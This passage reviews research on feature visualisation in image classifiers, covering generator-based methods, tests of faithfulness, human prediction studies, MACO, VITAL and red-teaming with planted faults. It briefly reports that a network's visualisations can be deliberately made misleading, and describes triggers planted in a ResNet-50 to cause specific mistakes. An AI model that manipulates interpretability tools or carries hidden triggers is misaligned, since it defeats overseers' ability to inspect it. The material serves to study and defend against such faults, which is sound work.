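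The experiment also doesn't test features that the generator can't draw. The alterations showed up in the images, so the generator could evidently draw them. Suppose the researchers had instead added a faint checkerboard of single pixels to half the photographs. A network could probably learn to detect it, but the fc6 code might not record it. The images generated for the two halves would then look much the same and wouldn't show the feature that separates them.

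### When a better-looking image is less faithful

If a neuron learned from blurred photographs, an accurate image of its preference is blurred. A generator that could produce only sharp photographs would make a more attractive but less accurate image.

A newer generator can make an image look better without adding information about the neuron, by drawing the irrelevant parts more convincingly. The paired searches with DeePSiM and BigGAN showed that a more photorealistic generator does not necessarily produce a higher activation.

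The same problem arises when the target changes. Images may look better for one network than for another because the first network's neurons are less specific. Those neurons would constrain less of each image and the generator would determine more of it, so the image could look more natural while revealing less about the neuron. The ResNet images of 2016 looked worse than CaffeNet's, but they were not necessarily less faithful.

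### How a network processes synthetic images

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann et al., 2023) compared the activations that synthetic images and photographs produce inside the network, instead of judging the images by eye. If a synthetic image shows what makes a "cat" neuron respond to cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. If it activates the cat neuron through different neurons, it doesn't explain how the network recognises real cats.

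They tested this on the output neurons of Inception-V1, which is another name for GoogLeNet. The output layer is convenient because everyone knows which category each neuron is meant to detect. For each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations produced by two images, which is high if the same neurons are relatively active for both. They did this for three kinds of pair:

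- two photographs of the same category (average similarity s_same)
- two photographs of different categories (s_diff)
- a photograph and a synthetic image for the same category (s_syn)

They then put the result on a common scale:

normalised similarity = (s_syn − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

The normalised similarity is 1 if the network processes the synthetic image as similarly to a photograph as it does another photograph of the same category, and 0 if the similarity is no higher than for an unrelated photograph. For example, if s_same is 0.5, s_diff is 0.3 and s_syn is 0.35, the normalised similarity is 0.25.

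Comparing every pair of ImageNet validation photographs would have taken about 1,800 years, so the researchers chose ten categories at random, with ten synthetic images for each, and sampled the pairs. Normalised similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, where photographs of cats were about as dissimilar to synthetic cats as to photographs of pizza. Similarity rose in the last third, but some rise is unsurprising because the search had optimised the synthetic images to activate a neuron at the end of the network. Other measures of similarity gave the same result.

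After a reviewer asked whether the images failed because they are unlike the network's training data, Geirhos and colleagues repeated the baselines with two other photograph collections, one of which contains no ImageNet categories. Except in the last few layers, the network still processed photographs of the same unfamiliar category much more similarly than it processed synthetic images and photographs. Unfamiliar subject matter therefore doesn't explain the result, although synthetic images may differ from the training data far more than the unfamiliar photographs do.

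The researchers made all their visualisations with the *lucent* library, which optimises an image directly under hand-designed constraints instead of using a learned generator. Such images tend to have unnatural colours and textures, which might partly explain the low similarity in early layers. A generator might reduce this effect.

But a higher score for a generator would be hard to interpret. The test can expose an image that activates a neuron by an unnatural route, but it can't detect natural content that the generator has added. Geirhos and colleagues say their test is necessary but not sufficient, and give an example much like the lawn mower. Suppose all the cows in the training data stand on grass, and a neuron responds only to grass. A visualisation of a realistic cow on grass would pass the test, because the network processes it much like the photographs, yet the cow has nothing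 to do with the neuron. A learned prior is especially likely to add such a cow. On CaffeNet, DeePSiM would have a further advantage, because it was trained to reproduce CaffeNet's features.

Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations misleading while barely changing how it classifies photographs. They recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network and form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always combining it with other methods.

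### What the highest activation leaves open

The paper's theoretical part is about what someone could predict from a perfect visualisation. Given the images that activate a neuron most and least, and their activations f_max and f_min, the person has to predict the neuron's activation f(x) for any other image x.

The trivial strategy of guessing (f_max + f_min)/2 every time is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no strategy can guarantee a smaller error if all the person knows is that the neuron belongs to a neural network. For any strategy and any neuron, another possible neuron has the same two images and the same two activations, but the strategy is wrong about it by at least half the range on some image. They also prove that the person can't always tell even whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

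One of the proofs uses an example that two pixels are enough to illustrate. Let the pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and take two neurons:

f₁ = x₁ and f₂ = 1 − x₂

One neuron responds to brightness in pixel 1 and ignores pixel 2, while another responds to darkness in pixel 2 and ignores pixel 1. The image with pixel 1 white and pixel 2 black gives both neurons their maximum activation of 1, and the reverse gives both their minimum of 0. A visualisation that returns only these two images can't distinguish the neurons, even though an all-white image gives the first an activation of 1 and the second an activation of 0.

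The first neuron in the example reaches its maximum whenever pixel 1 is white, whatever the value of pixel 2, so something other than the neuron must determine which of those images the search produces. In a generator-based search, the generator's prior partly determines this.

Stronger assumptions about the neuron help only in limited cases. The impossibility remains for networks trained in the usual way to minimise error, for functions made of flat pieces, and for functions that only rise as each pixel gets brighter. If the neuron's activation can change only slowly from one image to another, and the person knows a sufficiently low limit on how fast, they can tell which end of the range its activation for a new image is closer to. Exact prediction is possible for a constant function or a straight line in one variable, but neither describes a neuron that takes photographs as input.

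The theorems are about worst-case guarantees. They assume that an error on meaningless noise counts as much as an error on a photograph, and that the person knows only the visualisation and the type of function. They therefore don't show that visualisations usually mislead. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that their counterexamples are simple functions that ordinary training could plausibly produce. How often it does so is an open problem.

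The proofs also assume the exact maximum and minimum over all possible images, which no practical method finds. A generator-based search finds at best the maximum within the generator's range, so the theorems don't cover it as stated. Still, there is little reason to expect it to avoid the problem, because a learned prior adds information about photographs but not the missing information about how the neuron responds to other images.

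### Checks on the generator's share

The reconstruction test proposed earlier for medical scans can also reveal what a generator leaves out of ordinary photographs. But a poor reconstruction may only mean that the search for a code failed. Bau and colleagues reduce this problem by inverting only the later layers of the generator, which is easier. These layers can produce every image that the whole generator can, so if they can't reproduce an object, neither can the whole generator.

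Visualising the neuron with several generators helps identify features that a generator added, if the generators' biases differ. DeePSiM and BigGAN were both trained on ImageNet, so grass in both their mower images would be weak evidence that the neuron prefers grass. A generator trained without images of mowers on grass would be more informative. For the same reason, the babies and fingers that Despraz and colleagues obtained from a generator trained on dogs are useful evidence. Disagreement between generators is harder to interpret, because one of them may be unable to produce the feature.

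VITAL, a method by Görgün and colleagues, uses no generator. It adjusts the pixels until the image's activations in selected layers have a similar distribution to those of a set of reference photographs. For each channel (one pattern detector applied across the whole image), the program sorts both sets of activations and compares them rank by rank. Suppose a channel's activations are 2, 0 and 9 for the synthetic image, and 0, 1 and 5 for the photographs. Matching them by rank gives the synthetic image targets of 1, 0 and 5, so the search lowers the 2 and the 9. An image full of repeated pepper fragments would have too many high activations, so the search would remove some of the fragments.

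Görgün and colleagues report that VITAL's images are easier to understand than those from earlier methods for several architectures, including a ResNet-50 and vision transformers. But the reference photographs are now a source of bias. If most show mowers on grass, matching their activations will tend to produce grass. For hidden neurons, VITAL therefore weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the target neuron. In one example, a channel responds strongly to a picture's background, but the weighting gives it little influence because the target neuron detects ears. The main version for output neurons does not use these weights. Comparing VITAL with DGN-AM could still be useful, because a feature that appears only in DGN-AM's images may well have been added by its generator.

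Editing real photographs tests a suspected addition by the generator more directly. To test the grass, a researcher could replace it with concrete in mower photographs and measure the neuron's activation. A fall from 20 to 19 would mean that the neuron hardly depends on the grass, while a fall to 12 would mean that the grass in the synthetic image reflects a real preference. The edit itself might lower the activation by leaving unnatural edges, so a fair comparison would include photographs with the grass replaced by other grass. Zhou and colleagues made similar edits when they covered patches of photographs and removed objects from scenes. An editing program that fills the gap with a generative model would reintroduce the original problem in a milder form.

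Edits can also strengthen a feature. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a photograph, x₀, and changes it to activate a chosen neuron more strongly, without using a generator:

maximise a(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

Here h(x) is the activations in an early hidden layer, and the penalty makes the network process the edited image much as it processes the photograph. The researchers then applied the path comparison from *Don't trust your eyes*. The edited images followed paths similar to those of natural photographs of the category, and on average were even closer to the photographs than the photographs were to each other. With λ at zero, the paths moved away from those of natural images.

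This shows that synthetic images can pass the test without a learned generator. Part of this success comes from the method's design, however, because the search begins with a photograph and the penalty acts on the hidden activations that the test compares. The researchers also warn that editing a photograph this way shows what would increase a neuron's activation, which may be something that was never in the photograph. When they edited a picture of an iguana to activate the "school bus" neuron, the result contained features of a school bus, even though the network had found nothing like a bus in the original and the iguana was among the images that suppressed that neuron. To reduce the confusion, they add a mask that reveals the changes only where the original photograph already contributed to the activation.

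## Whether the images help people predict what a neuron does

People may draw the wrong conclusion about a neuron even from a visualisation that looks natural and activates it strongly. Researchers can test this by showing someone a neuron's visualisations and then two new images, and asking which image activates the neuron more. They can check the answer against the neuron's measured activations, so nobody has to judge by eye whether the visualisation was good.

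### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran what they believe was the first such test on hidden layers, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They used Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet) and treated each channel as one neuron by averaging its activation over all positions in the image. Participants saw nine images that activate the neuron strongly and nine that activate it weakly. The images were either photographs or synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' method, which relies on hand-designed priors. The two new images were always photographs, one from each end of the neuron's activation range.

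In the first experiment, with 10 participants, people chose correctly 82% of the time after seeing synthetic images and 92% after seeing photographs. Without either, they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. With photographs they were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. In a second experiment with 23 participants, accuracy was again higher with photographs (91% against 72%), and experts did no better than lay people. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy fell to about 73% for photographs and 65% for synthetic images.

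Accuracy in a two-way choice includes lucky guesses. If a person knows the answer in a fraction k of the trials and guesses in the rest, the accuracy is

p = k + (1 − k)/2, which gives k = 2p − 1

By this rough calculation, participants in the first experiment knew the answer in 64% of trials with synthetic images and 84% with photographs.

The comparison may favour photographs, because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. But people can also do well on the test by relying on misleading correlations. If a neuron responds to lawn mowers and ignores grass, someone who wrongly believes that it responds to grass will still choose a mower on a lawn over a cat on a sofa. A generator that adds grass could therefore score well while misrepresenting what the neuron responds to.

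### Covering part of a photograph

Such mistakes are more likely to lower a participant's score in a later test. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, took photographs that strongly activate a neuron and made two copies of each. They covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels in each copy, choosing the position that left the activation lowest in one and highest in the other. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation. Someone who thought the mower neuron responded to grass would tend to pick the wrong one.

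The experiments involved 323 online workers and two of the researchers. Each of the five main conditions had 50 workers, who completed 18 trials covering two branches in each of nine layers of Inception-V1. The synthetic images again came from Olah and colleagues' method.

Accuracy was about 67% with synthetic images and between 66% and 67% with photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred outside the most important patch. It was 60% with no visualisations, the only condition that differed significantly from the others. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible would have given about 63%. The two researchers, who fully understood the task, scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the workers, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

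Synthetic images are supposed to separate the features that drive a neuron from those that merely accompany them in photographs. They showed no measurable advantage in the one test designed to reveal this. However, the test itself may limit people's accuracy, because its fixed-size square can cover only part of the relevant feature.

### Nine networks and a harder choice

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether larger networks are easier to understand, again by asking people to choose between two photographs. The study covered 767 neurons from nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. More than 1,900 people took part, and about 30 of them were tested on each neuron.

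People were about 80% accurate with photographs for every network. They were less accurate with synthetic images for all seven networks that had them. The researchers made none for the two vision transformers because there was no generally accepted method and they found one step of an existing procedure hard to justify.

Transfer is also a problem for hand-designed priors, whose settings researchers had mostly tuned on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore stopped each search based on the relative activation it reached, and adjusted the penalty that keeps a neuron's images varied. Even so, synthetic images tended to help people less with more accurate networks.

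Nguyen and colleagues saw a decline on deeper networks in 2016. A mismatch with an encoder isn't the only possible cause of such a decline, because the 2023 images also became less helpful on some newer networks, even though they were made without a CaffeNet-based generator. Architecture can't be the whole explanation either, because synthetic images were significantly more helpful for a robust ResNet-50 than for an ordinary one with the same design.

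The researchers then made the choice slightly harder for neurons in an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained with CLIP. They replaced the most extreme test photographs with less extreme ones, starting at the 99th percentile of each neuron's activations. People's accuracy fell sharply with photographs and almost to chance with synthetic images. They had apparently learned to recognise a neuron's extreme cases without understanding how it responds to less extreme images.

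### What this implies for learned generators

All three studies used hand-designed priors, so they are only indirect evidence about DGN-AM. Gale and colleagues showed people images from PPGN, but asked them to name a common object rather than predict what a neuron does.

Generator-made images might be more helpful because they look more familiar. Some participants in the first study found the synthetic images exhausting to interpret, and a whole object with natural colours may be easier to compare with a photograph. But photographs may have been more informative because each one is a real example of an image that activates the neuron, whereas a generator can produce a natural-looking combination of features that never occurs in the data.

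The studies set a standard for generators, whose images should lead to better predictions than the photographs that most activate a neuron. If DGN-AM's images don't meet it, their main value must lie elsewhere, for example in revealing features that the photographs lack.

Each participant in the 2021 experiment saw only one kind of visualisation, so researchers could easily add a group that sees DGN-AM images and compare it with the existing groups. To test transfer, they would have to run the whole experiment on both CaffeNet and ResNet-50. If DGN-AM images were as helpful as photographs on CaffeNet but much less helpful on ResNet-50, that would be better evidence of poor transfer than a difference in how the images look.

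### Fixing the frequencies with MACO

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) introduced MACO to make visualisation work on modern networks without a learned generator. They avoid generators because it is unclear what the generator adds, but they say that generators give interpretable images even for large networks. This claim supports transfer, though the paper doesn't test it.

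MACO uses the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, r, which is its strength, and a phase, φ, which determines where its crests lie. The search keeps the magnitudes at their average for a set of natural photographs and changes only the phases:

maximise over φ: the average over τ of a(τ(F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))))

F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image. τ stands for random changes to that image, here added noise and a crop that covers a quarter of it on average.

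Changing the phases shifts the waves relative to one another, and an edge forms where many crests line up. The search can still draw outlines this way, but it can't fill the image with high frequencies. Fel and colleagues found that when the target was a vision transformer, Olah and colleagues' method produced images with far more high-frequency energy than photographs have. They did not see this in older networks such as VGG.

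The constraint can also exclude something a neuron responds to. If a neuron prefers fine stripes with more high-frequency energy than the average photograph, MACO cannot supply the extra energy. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image may need to depart from natural frequencies. Unlike a generator's omissions, this restriction is known exactly in advance.

On 500 output neurons in each of three networks, two vision transformers and a ResNet, MACO produced images closer to photographs by Fréchet Inception Distance than Olah and colleagues' method or an older pixel-based one. This held in all three networks. Six other classifiers assigned between 48% and 97% of MACO's images to the intended category, against 20% to 64% for Olah and colleagues' method. As with fooling images, this measures how well finished images transfer to other classifiers.

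Again, more natural images produced lower activation. On one of the transformers, removing the random crops, the noise and a mask that hides unimportant areas raised the average activation from 5.1 to 11.7, but it also increased the images' distance from photographs from 211 to 325.

Fel and colleagues left generator-based methods out of the benchmark because a learned prior would inevitably score well on resemblance to photographs. That is a good reason to exclude them from the resemblance scores, but a weaker one for excluding them from a test of how well people can predict what a neuron does.

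Fel and colleagues tested MACO's images by adapting the task with covered photographs, and analysed the answers of 174 people. The neurons were the outputs for 19 categories in VGG-16, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. MACO's images helped significantly more than Olah and colleagues' images, which were not significantly better than no images.

The paper reports that, without the mask, MACO raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.92 compared with no images. This multiplies the odds by about 2.5, so someone who would otherwise be right 60% of the time would be right about 79% of the time.

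These results don't show that MACO is better than photographs, because no group saw photographs as visualisations. Output neurons are also easier to predict than hidden ones, since a recognisable picture of the category shows most of what the neuron does.

People found the vision transformer significantly harder to predict than the other two networks. The study shows that MACO helped overall, but gives little evidence on whether it helped equally on each network. The researchers chose a statistical model in which the benefit is the same for every network, but that model and one that lets the benefit vary fitted the data almost equally well.

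### VITAL on convolutional networks and transformers

VITAL, which matches a synthetic image's activations to those of reference photographs, has a similar purpose. Görgün and colleagues tested it on three convolutional networks and two vision transformers. They compared it with four methods that don't use a learned generator: MACO, Olah and colleagues' method, and two methods that reconstruct typical images of a category. In one test, they used CLIP to assign each image to a category.

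| Target network | Photographs | VITAL | MACO | Olah and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 69.1% | 66.6% | 12.9% | 6.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 65.7% | 63.5% | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 70.6% | 58.7% | 9.3% | 4.9% |
| ViT-L-16 | 64.8% | 68.2% | 3.9% | 1.7% |
| ViT-L-32 | 65.8% | 56.0% | 17.5% | 10.3% |

The percentages are the shares of images that CLIP assigned to the right category. VITAL did far better than the other two methods on every architecture. But on ViT-L-16, CLIP classified VITAL's images correctly more often than real photographs, which suggests that the score favours typical-looking images. This gives VITAL an advantage because it copies statistics from photographs of the category, whether or not the output neuron depends on those statistics.

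Other classifiers recognised at least 82% of MACO's images for a ResNet in Fel and colleagues' test, but the target ResNet-50 itself recognised 29% in Görgün and colleagues' test. The networks, image sizes and search settings differed, so a poor score may partly reflect how the researchers ran a method.

For hidden neurons, Görgün and colleagues compared synthetic images with the 50 photographs that activate each neuron most. On average over 90 ResNet-50 neurons, a VITAL image had a 56% chance of activating the neuron more strongly than a photograph from that set, and a MACO image had a 26% chance. XDream's generator-made images usually activated neurons more strongly than the best photograph did. XDream was tested on different networks and neurons, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they provide no evidence that avoiding a generator, as VITAL and MACO do, leads to higher activations.

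In one study, 58 participants rated how well images matched category names or photographs, and described other images in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. The ratings for hidden neurons are weak evidence because participants compared the images with photographs that strongly activate the neuron, and VITAL models its images on photographs of the same kind. Görgün and colleagues also report that VITAL did best in a second study based on the covered-photograph task, which is closer to a test of prediction.

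### Global structure without a generator

The main argument for a learned generator is that it keeps the parts of an object in plausible places. MACO fixes only the strength of each wave, and VITAL's matching ignores position. If a channel that detects eyes has activations of 5, 5, 0 and 0 at four positions, VITAL's comparison gives the same result whether the two eyes are side by side or in opposite corners. Channels in deeper layers respond to larger arrangements, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that every method they tested has difficulty with complex spatial arrangements, and that VITAL's image of a Persian cat had an unrealistic structure.

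This should be less of a problem for DGN-AM's generator, because its code describes the whole image. But an image of a whole cat helps people predict a neuron's activation only if the neuron responds to how the cat's parts are arranged. If it responds to fur, people who see the whole cat may underestimate its activation for a close-up of fur.

### Finding faults that researchers planted

Photographs are limited as a baseline because they can't reveal a response to something the collection doesn't contain. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) built a test around this limitation in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They trained a ResNet-50 to make specific mistakes, so they knew the cause of each one, and checked whether synthetic images helped people discover it.

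They planted 12 faults, each with its own trigger. Four triggers were small pictures pasted into a photograph, such as a smiley face that made the network label the photograph "bullfrog". Another four changed the style of the whole photograph, for instance to resemble elephant skin. The last four were ordinary objects, such as a fork that made the network label the photograph "cicada".

Nine tools then generated images for each wrong answer without access to the trigger. For each tool, 100 people tried to pick the trigger from eight options, and another 100 saw the images from all the tools together. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

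| Tool | What the search changes | Learned generator | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | A pattern added to photographs | No | Among the worst |
| Fourier visualisation of the output neuron | The waves that make up an image | No | Among the worst |
| Fourier visualisation of hidden neurons | The waves that make up an image | No | Among the worst |
| CPPN visualisation of the output neuron | A small network that draws the image | No | Among the best |
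| CPPN visualisation of hidden neurons | A small network that draws the image | No | Worse than for the output neuron |
| Adversarial patch | The pixels of a pasted patch | No | Below the best tools |
| Feature-level patch | A generator's internal activations | Yes | Among the best |
| Feature-level patch, second version | The generator's weights | Yes | Among the best |
| SNAFUE | The choice of a real image patch | Yes, to guide the choice | Among the best |

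A CPPN is a small network that generates an image and has not been trained on photographs. The patch tools search for a picture that can be pasted into many different photographs to make the target network give the wrong answer. SNAFUE makes such patches with BigGAN, then searches for real image patches that the target network processes similarly.

The ordinary adversarial patch and the two feature-level patches are all designed to cause the same mistake, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the generator's effect. People did better with the generator-made patches, which is some evidence that a generator can make images more informative as well as more attractive. However, the tools also differed in their other constraints.

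A learned generator wasn't necessary, however, because the CPPN images of the output neuron were also among the best. The Fourier images of the same neuron were among the worst, so how a search represents an image can matter a great deal even without a learned prior.

The results bear on transfer because the target was a ResNet-50, the architecture for which DGN-AM's images had looked poor in 2016. They suggest that generators can help people understand such a network, but they don't show that the CaffeNet-based generator would, because Casper and colleagues used other generators and searched for patches that cause mistakes rather than whole images that activate a neuron.

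No single tool let people identify the trigger more than half the time, and none worked well for the style triggers. Combining all the tools gave the best average, but not by a statistically significant margin. Images of hidden neurons helped less than images of the output neuron, perhaps because the network uses many neurons at once to detect a trigger.

Casper and colleagues gave CLIP the same choices, and it did worse than people. CLIP's recognition of VITAL's images may therefore not be a reliable substitute for human understanding.

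The test may be easier than finding a real fault, because networks tend to learn planted triggers unusually strongly. The pasted pictures caused the intended mistake in 92% to 98% of cases, compared with 31% to 43% for the ordinary objects. The ordinary objects are probably closer to the faults a network might pick up from its training data, but there were only four, so the results may depend heavily on which ones the researchers chose.
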